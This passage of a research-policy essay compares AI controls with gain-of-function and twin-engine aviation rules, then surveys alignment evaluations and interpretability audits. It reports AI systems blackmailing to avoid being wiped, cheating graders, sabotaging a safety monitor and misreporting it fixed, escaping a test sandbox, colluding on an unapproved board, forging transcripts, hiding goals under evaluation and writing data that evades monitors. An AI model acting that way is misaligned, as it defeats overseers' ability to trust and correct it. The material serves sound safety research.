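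In a statement quoted by the Lifeboat Foundation, NIH said that the pause would last until "a robust and broad deliberative process" led to a new policy. This condition required no particular finding about risk. The pause would end once officials adopted a policy, whether they had concluded that the experiments were very dangerous or hardly dangerous at all.

In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services published a framework for reviewing proposals, and the funding pause on gain-of-function research ended the same day. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) gives the framework as the reason. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) calls the framework a condition for lifting the ban and says independent experts would assess the safety, benefits and ethics of each proposal before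 the department considered it.

So the pause ended because the government had created a review process. The government had assessed the risks and benefits of the research during the pause, but it used that evidence to design the process and left later panels to decide whether an experiment was safe enough. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, Francis Collins, then director of NIH, said the policy was not a significant shift, since NIH had continued to fund some of these experiments during the pause. A critic in the same article was still not persuaded that the work was likely to do more good than harm.

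The settlement lasted less than eight years. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend or review "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and a stricter policy followed in the summer of 2026, as described in a Chinese report, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The government will no longer fund seven categories of experiment, including those that might make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading the immune system. An independent board takes over review from the funding agencies, and violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Forty projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half of them study tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

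The change followed years of argument, still unresolved, over whether Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory. The pause had ended, and restrictions returned, without an agreed measurement of the risk. Huxiu quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, as saying that the new policy could prove too loose or too strict. Researchers also complain that they cannot tell in advance which experiments break it. AI companies could face the same difficulty under a rule that bans capabilities research but permits safety research. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports a further objection, that restricting carefully regulated work could leave countries less prepared for the next outbreak.

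### Twin-engine airliners

If one engine of a two-engine airliner fails over an ocean, the other has to carry the plane to an airport. The longer that takes, the greater the chance that the second engine will fail too. The FAA's *AC 120-42B* (2008) describes the rule that a twin-engine plane without special approval must stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured at its one-engine speed in still air.

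In 1985 the FAA began to let some airlines fly further from an airport, under a programme called ETOPS. It used its existing power to grant exceptions, and the FAA (2003) later wrote that it had "carefully controlled and monitored" the flights. The limit rose to 120 minutes from an airport and then to 180. Some steps were much smaller. A 138-minute approval let a plane fly only 15% further than a 120-minute one, and even for that step, current FAA rules require the airline to train its maintenance staff, dispatchers and crews in the differences. A special approval for the North Pacific allowed 207 minutes, which is 15% more than 180.

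A manufacturer can qualify an aircraft by showing how its engines have performed in service. The FAA's *Appendix K* asks for at least 250,000 engine-hours across the world fleet of that combination of airframe and engine. The FAA may accept fewer hours if there are compensating factors, such as experience with the engine on another aircraft, but a significant part of the experience must come from the candidate itself. The fleet's shutdown rate, averaged over the previous 12 months, must also be low enough for the permitted flying time. After approval, the FAA (2007) requires the fleet to stay within these limits:

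| Permitted time from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent for eight-hour flights |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 at approval, 0.02 after required corrections | 1 in 1,250, then 1 in 3,100 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 3,100 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 6,200 |

The last column follows a Defense Daily calculation that counts an eight-hour flight as 16 engine-hours. At the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, 250,000 engine-hours would produce about five shutdowns, and the passengers would survive nearly all of them.

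These minor failures can also be used to estimate the chance of the disaster that the FAA wants to prevent, the loss of both engines, which is too rare to measure by counting crashes. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the chance that either engine shuts down during an eight-hour flight is about 16 × 0.00002, or 0.00032. If this happens three hours from an airport, the chance that the remaining engine also fails on the way is about 3 × 0.00002, or 0.00006. Multiplying the two gives roughly 2 in 100 million flights.

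The multiplication is valid only if the engines fail independently. A plane that runs out of fuel loses both at once, and a fire in the hold can bring it down with both engines running. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) therefore addresses fuel exhaustion, cargo fires and loss of cabin pressure separately. The rule made approvals beyond 180 minutes generally available. Boeing (2015), which sells the planes, says properly equipped twinjets can now fly the best route between almost any two points on earth. The rule also extended ETOPS requirements to passenger planes with three or four engines when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport.

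### How far the comparison with AI research goes

Experts' 1977 conclusions about E. coli K-12 still applied when NIH exempted the strain in 1981, because it had stayed much the same. The FAA likewise approves a particular airframe with a particular engine, and gives only partial credit for experience with other combinations. A control on automated AI research, however, has to cover models that nobody has built yet. The nearest equivalent to the K-12 exemption would cover one named model, with fixed weights, doing one kind of work in one setting. A company could collect evidence for such an exemption, but it would have to start again with the next model, and the old one would soon be of little commercial interest.

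Biologists could also weaken their bacterium without spoiling the experiment, because it only had to copy DNA. An AI company wants its research model to be as capable as possible, so weakening it enough to make it harmless would defeat the purpose. Physical containment transfers better to AI. The sealed datacentre in Buhl and colleagues' safety case is like a P4 laboratory for an AI research agent, although the agent's research results still have to leave it.

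AI companies have an advantage over airlines because they can gather experience much faster. Thirty twin-engine planes flying 12 hours a day would need almost a year to reach 250,000 engine-hours. Ten thousand copies of an AI agent would work that many hours in just over a day. Assessors could use the chip-hour records that Larsen and Dean propose to compare incidents per million chip-hours across companies. Some failures are also survivable. For example, OpenAI's agents did little damage when they attacked outside systems in 2026.

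Those failures are harder to count. A pilot knows when an engine has stopped, but a model's sabotage of research may go unnoticed. Fewer recorded incidents could mean that models are behaving better or that they are hiding bad behaviour better. Unlike an engine, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Multiplying separate failure rates, as the FAA does, would be especially risky here. If an agent and the model checking its work come from the same company and share much of their training, they may have the same faults, and one cause could disable both. Multiplying their failure rates would then greatly underestimate the danger.

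Steps this small would be easy to apply to a compute cap, but there may not be time for many of them. Raising a 15% cap by the same proportion as the FAA's step from 120 to 138 minutes would take it to about 17%. The FAA took 22 years to get from its first exceptions to the 2007 rule, and NIH took five years to get from the Guidelines to the exemption for E. coli K-12. The AI Futures Project expects domestic controls on AI to provide about a year. The steps must also be reversible. The FAA can again require a plane to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, and its next flight will be as safe as before the limit was relaxed. But reimposing a compute cap would not repair a successor that an earlier model had already corrupted.

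The bodies that judged whether risky work could go ahead have varied in their independence. The FAA doesn't sell aircraft, but it ran the ETOPS programme in cooperation with airlines and manufacturers. NIH both funded and oversaw gene splicing. Walters thinks there are good theoretical reasons to separate those jobs, but that the arrangement worked reasonably well because NIH's committee met in public, published its records and took in more outsiders. When the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, wanted its own opinion, it appointed a board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they allowed the research with a few restrictions beyond the NIH rules.

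NIH could also take away the grants of researchers who broke the rules, as it did to Martin Cline after he used recombinant DNA to treat two patients without authorisation. It had no such power over private industry, where compliance was voluntary. Compliance would also be voluntary for an AI company that funds its own research, unless a legislature gave someone the power to enforce the rules.

Recombinant DNA turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared. Fredrickson warns against using this hindsight to judge the caution at Asilomar, and the warning also applies to the decision to relax the rules. NIH acted largely on expert agreement, before its formal programme of risk experiments had begun. If the experts had been wrong, the same procedure could still have led NIH to lift the controls.

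## What can tests of a model's behaviour show?

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, including when it has reason not to. Their results are the closest thing AI has to an engine's failure rate. A company seeking to lift a control would probably offer these results early, since they are quick to produce and are simple percentages.

### How an alignment evaluation works

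In a honeypot test, the tester writes a scenario that gives the model a reason to misbehave, then scores what the model does. In one of Anthropic's honeypots, the model handles a company's email and learns that an employee is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. The model could try to save itself by blackmailing him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses this scenario and two others, in which the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

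The temptation can also be an ordinary shortcut. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat to complete everyday tasks, a behaviour AI researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared between teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

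Scoring is easy when the environment records the forbidden act. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable cheats into coding tasks because people and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. Real research runs are much harder to score. Meta's HackBench (杨亮, 2026, *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*) contains 169 records of AI research agents at work. In 41, the agent cheated of its own accord, and in the other 128 the researchers inserted the cheat. A record contains 264 commands on average, and typically only one is the cheat. Claude Opus 5, the best model at finding these commands, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms.

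A measured cheating rate may therefore be too low. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that its detection tool may have missed some successful cheats in its own counts, though its reviewers confirmed every one they reported.

The tester then has to argue that the model would behave similarly in real use. A score on the blackmail scenario matters only if the model would respond to a real chance to sabotage its successor in much the same way. That argument can fail because real work contains opportunities to misbehave that no tester thought of, or because the model recognises the test. Results can also depend on the details of the scenario. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* describes four scenarios in which the amount of cheating depended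 heavily on the wording of the prompt.

### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives cheating rates for 20 models. According to Faisal, the company tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
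|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true cheating rate on these scenarios could be nearly double the reported one. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. Developers can evidently reduce cheating, since Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

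These figures are relevant to more dangerous work if cheating on low-stakes tasks is a sign of larger problems, an inference that Cawley (2026) quotes in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Faisal reports some evidence for it. In research that Anthropic published in August, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A low cheating rate is much weaker evidence that larger problems are absent. It does little to rule out scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective, because a scheming model would have good reason not to cheat on ordinary tasks.

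*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. Among five OpenAI and Anthropic models that attempted cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%, according to a Chinese account by Zhidongxi (2026). In one case, a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code to reach internet services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. Reading the models' written reasoning did not expose every case, and the models did not always admit to breaking the rules when researchers asked, so assessors can't replace careful scoring with questioning the models.

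### Testing the test

To validate an alignment evaluation, researchers can train some models to misbehave, mix them with normal ones and see whether the tester can identify the misbehaving ones. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tried this on the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extensive knowledge of Anthropic's internal work, and trained three copies to sabotage that work. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one copy made the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns return nothing and reported that the service was fixed.

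An automated auditing agent called Petri then tested the three saboteurs and two benign models, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to examine the results without knowing which model was which. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

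On its own, Petri would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but its overall report left out the examples of sabotage by the other two, and their average scores were no worse than the benign models'. Bowman found those two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The benign models in this experiment misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to identify from their average scores. Still, a company that let AI run the whole audit could miss the evidence of sabotage.

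Three catches out of three are also too few to establish a high detection rate. An audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch three in a row about one time in twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that an audit catches at least 90% would require 29 catches in a row, on a fair sample of the saboteurs that matter.

Treutlein and colleagues call these three saboteurs overt, because their training did not teach them to hide. They leave for future work saboteurs that conceal their aims and saboteurs that recognise an audit. A validation strong enough to support lifting a control would need to include both kinds. Even then, a model deliberately trained to sabotage might behave differently from one that acquired a bad objective by accident.

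### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails each trial independently with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a tester sees none, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, that rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

To show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, a tester therefore needs 300,000 trials without a failure. If the model fails once, the tester needs about 474,000 trials. Even at that failure rate, a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day could see ten failures daily. That might be tolerable if the failures were careless shortcuts, but ten acts of sabotage could be enough to corrupt a successor model.

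Software engineers ran into this limit decades ago. The usual target for the most critical aircraft software is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible test could establish such a rate. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so even 10,000 copies running in parallel would take more than 11 years to accumulate it. Having separate teams write several versions of the program and multiplying the versions' failure rates would solve this only if the failures were independent, and no feasible experiment could establish that at such low rates.

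Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if a program has run for *t* hours without failing, an observer who started with no opinion about it should give only about even odds that it will do so for another *t* hours. Anyone who is convinced after a realistic amount of testing that a program is extremely reliable must have been nearly convinced beforehand. They also considered other evidence, such as a good development process and experience with similar programs, and did not think it could justify the remaining confidence.

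An AI company could collect 300,000 trials quickly by running many copies of an agent at once. But the bound requires trials that are independent and represent the real work, and runs of one model in slightly varied scenarios meet neither condition. Running the same scenario five times measures how consistently the model behaves in it, but reveals almost nothing about how the model would behave in a scenario nobody has written. If a model behaved perfectly in all 25 of Gray Swan's scenarios, it could still cheat in up to 11% of real situations, even if Gray Swan had drawn the scenarios at random from real work.

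Tests show even less when a model misbehaves only under rare conditions. If a model would sabotage its successor only when it had direct access to the training run, a million tests without that access would include no relevant trials.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers train models to behave well and then test them, so a good score may mean only that the training resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three honeypots. After they trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI in a very similar situation refused to misbehave, the rate fell only to 15%. When the transcripts also explained the AI's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a dataset nearly three times as large, it fell to about 1%.

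That improvement was partly an illusion. Models trained on honeypot-like scenarios did not misbehave less in a separate automated audit. The training made the test less useful without making the model much safer, which is why Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never used blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had none.

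A very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked better. It cut the honeypot rate to about 1% with one twenty-eighth as much data, and also gave the best score for misaligned behaviour in the broader audit. Other training used documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act) and stories about admirable AIs. A large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

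These results give assessors a reason to trust a test more when nothing like it appeared in training. But the results come mainly from older and smaller models, and Kutasov and colleagues say their audits cannot rule out scenarios in which Claude would take catastrophic action. A year after the original blackmail experiments, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

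Similar training can also produce different models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had two models read different documents about how they were meant to behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. An assessor who knows only the last stage of a model's training, and has seen it behave well on similar examples, may therefore wrongly predict how it will behave elsewhere.

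Misbehaviour can be just as hard to find when it comes from the training data. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. Developers can suppress this effect on the standard test in several ways, but *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) describes a finding that it reappears when prompts resemble the original training data.

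Screening the data beforehand doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write training data that could get past a monitor like those Anthropic uses in production and still leave a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. But agents that automate AI research also write training data, so a model with a hidden objective might be able to pass that objective on through data that looks harmless.

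Most alignment evaluations test one agent at a time, while automated research may involve thousands. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's work had been accepted, 94% cheated, and when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still did. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new problems with no teammates' work in view, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

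Something similar had already happened outside a controlled experiment. Faisal writes that when OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems in July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used an unapproved bulletin board to exchange more than 70,000 messages about how to fool their grader. Testing agents one at a time could greatly underestimate how often they cheat when they can communicate.

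### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The models they tested are now well behind the frontier.

One of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained in 2026 shows how this ability could defeat a test. Someone who appeared to be an employee pressed it to release another AI model without authorisation. In its private reasoning, the saboteur wrote that it had a hidden goal of harming Anthropic, but that if the request was a test, refusing might build trust and earn it more autonomy "for actual sabotage". It checked the employee's story, found it false and refused. A trustworthy model would have acted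 the same way, so only the private reasoning revealed the hidden goal.

Experiments also provide evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions such as lying about its work. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But o3 acted covertly less often when it treated the situation as a test in its reasoning than when it did not. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

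Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well whenever it recognises one. A measured failure rate of 1% would then correspond to 10% in real use. Only 30,000 of 300,000 clean trials would be informative, so the upper bound on the failure rate in real use would weaken from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the model recognised every test, no number of clean trials could bound that rate.

Testers have tried to make it harder for models to recognise tests. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have read about it. Gray Swan's secrecy serves a similar purpose. Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteurs on real internal usage to find out whether Petri could imitate that usage well enough to provoke sabotage, and it could. But realism is hardest to achieve where it matters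 most, because a model may reasonably doubt that a company would give it an unguarded chance to take over its successor's training.

Testers can instead correct for test awareness after the runs. They can discard runs in which the model mentions a test, or edit such remarks out of its reasoning and see whether it acts differently. Both methods miss awareness that the model never puts into words, so some researchers look for it in the model's internals. None of these corrections produces a known recognition rate for the calculation above.

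### Why a failed test is worth more than a passed one

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due in ChatGPT and Codex in October and could do more complex tasks with less human help, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) says it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other of whether it reported its actions accurately. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) calls this "a potentially dangerous combination". An agent that oversteps its task and misreports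 what it did would be a particular problem in AI research, where people rely on its reports.

OpenAI could make this decision without solving any of the problems above. It did not need to know how often GPT-6.1 Astra would deceive people in real use, or to show that its tests covered every danger, because a model that misbehaves in a test despite having reason to look good may well behave worse outside it.

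Some invented but plausible numbers illustrate the imbalance. Suppose assessors think there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and their test flags 60% of scheming models and 5% of the others. If the test flags the model, the chance that it is scheming rises to 57%. If the model passes, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. With a risk limit of 1% a year, the company could then accept safeguards with up to a 22% chance of failing against a scheming model, compared with 10% before the test. This is a real gain, but the company would still need good safeguards. It also couldn't remove the remaining doubt by repeating the test, because a scheming model that passed once would probably pass again.

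Repeated testing of *different* versions creates another problem. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table, and its developers may well have fixed what was wrong with GPT-6.1. In general, though, a developer who keeps revising a model until it passes will sometimes end up with one that has learned to pass the test but is still flawed. If each flawed version has a 40% chance of passing, and the chances are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one of three will pass. A company that cites a passing score as grounds for lifting a control should therefore disclose how many versions failed first, and whether it used the test to revise them.

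## What can examining a model's internals add?

Two models can behave identically in every test and still differ in what they would do with direct access to their successor's training. If one of them is scheming, the difference must exist somewhere in its internal computations, which the developer can record. Interpretability is the study of these computations, and an interpretability audit searches them for hidden objectives or deception.

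Without such an audit, investigators depend on what a model does and writes. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation of the July attack by OpenAI's agents. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, working from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts. But the agents had looked for ways to forge their transcripts, and METR found small successful forgeries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators could not query the main model, and neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions any examination of its internals.

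Written reasoning may also reveal less as models improve. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also notes that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### How the methods work

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token (a word or part of one) has a long list of numbers, called an activation, which holds what the model has computed so far. Most methods for examining a model's internals start from these activations.

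A probe checks an activation for one concept. Researchers record activations from examples that involve the concept and examples that don't, such as runs with and without cheating, then fit a weight to each number in the activation so that the weighted sum is high when the concept is present. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking with little enough computation to monitor agents in real time. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probes are "really boring" but work. A probe can mislead by picking up something that merely accompanied the concept in its examples, such as task difficulty. This is a serious problem when probing for scheming, because most of the examples would have to come from models that researchers had told or trained to scheme.

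Sparse autoencoders break an activation into many concepts at once. Researchers developed them because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, a problem that nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, calls superposition. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each activation *h* as

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a feature, and each *a* is the strength of that feature. Nearly all the strengths are zero. People or AI models work out what a feature means by reading the text that activates it most. They can get this wrong, and the dictionary may have no feature for the concept an auditor needs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) argues that single neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In the paper's tests,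 neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Tracing starts from one prompt and one answer, and estimates how strongly each feature influenced the answer. Anthropic used it when Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a calculation tool. Testers had rigged the tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which might have been a sign of deception. The trace showed that the model had already worked out 491 before it saw the tool's result, and that this earlier answer influenced it more than the tool did. A trace covers only one answer, though. Researchers can read a model's weights to get a more general account, but the weights can be misleading. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that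 two features that never occur together can still have a strong connection, which looks important but does nothing useful.

In steering, researchers change an activation while the model is running to see whether its behaviour changes. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When each question came with a statement of harmful intent, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Turning down a single feature associated with refusal raised it to 93%, which is good evidence that the feature was causing the wrong answers. But steering can also create new behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, found that models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have.

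*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that turns activations into ordinary text. The method starts with two copies of the model. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. After training, the descriptions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

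These descriptions are easy to read, but they contain invented details. Claims about the general theme of a text are right more often than specific ones, and claims that recur across several tokens are more reliable. The researchers could establish this only for claims they could check against the text the model was reading, and nobody can check claims about the model's goals that way.

### Blind audits of planted objectives

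In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective that researchers had planted in a model. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented academic paper. The paper listed 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

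Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in this audit and the early audits that followed it depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained documents describing the planted flaw. Auditors of a real model could also search its training data, but they would probably find no document describing a flaw that arose naturally.

AI agents did much worse than the teams at first. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It solved the same audit 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs. The auditor that identified all three of Anthropic's overt saboteurs in January 2026 used only behavioural tests. But in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors without access to internals could not identify models that were deliberately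 underperforming.

AuditBench is the largest comparison of auditing tools among these experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or flattering users. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could submit ten guesses per run, and one correct guess counted as success.

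| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Many prompts that make the model continue raw text | No | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make it write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many prompts that supply the first words of its answer | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

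The three best tools put the model in unusual situations, where its training not to confess may have less effect. Similarly, when one of Anthropic's saboteurs was prompted with "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to insert backdoors into the company's systems. The human auditor missed this clue.

Whether the internal tools helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. They lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. On the hardest models, which had also learned from demonstrations of the behaviour, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

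Part of the trouble was that the agent failed to follow up on useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. In a more successful case, the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 without it. A more capable agent, or a person, might get more from the same tools.

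In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues re-examined the Marks model with an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents that could read activations as text found the root cause without access to training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders made no reliable difference. However, the researchers chose which layer to read because earlier work had found the relevant feature there. When they read a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the reward model. An auditor who doesn't know the model's objective may not know which layer to read.

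### Flaws that nobody planted

Researchers usually plant a flaw through short, narrow training, which changes a small and fairly readable part of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that naturally occurring flaws may be more spread out and therefore harder to find. Shone and Dunlap look for planted behaviours by comparing each neuron before and after the narrow training. If a flaw developed gradually, there may be no earlier version of the model without it to use for comparison.

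Every AuditBench model also had a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a sound model. In one respect, the planted flaws may be harder to find than natural faults such as carelessness, because researchers trained the models to hide them. This difference doesn't apply to scheming, which itself involves concealment.

Developers have used internal evidence to investigate several flaws that arose naturally. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations showed that it had begun treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied. This led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

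A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, also described in the model's system card (the safety document published with a model), is closer to deception. During training, the model was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The activation descriptions referred to a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, but the model's written output mentioned none of this. The evidence comes from a single transcript, read with a tool that sometimes invents details, but an audit for scheming would need this kind of evidence.

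Anthropic's researchers have also used the method to look for evaluation awareness in 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. In ten, it flagged signs of awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, compared with 4% in a sample of the company's internal coding sessions. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that these percentages do not measure how often the model recognises a test. In the blackmail scenario, the method flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model wrote that it suspected a test, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response.

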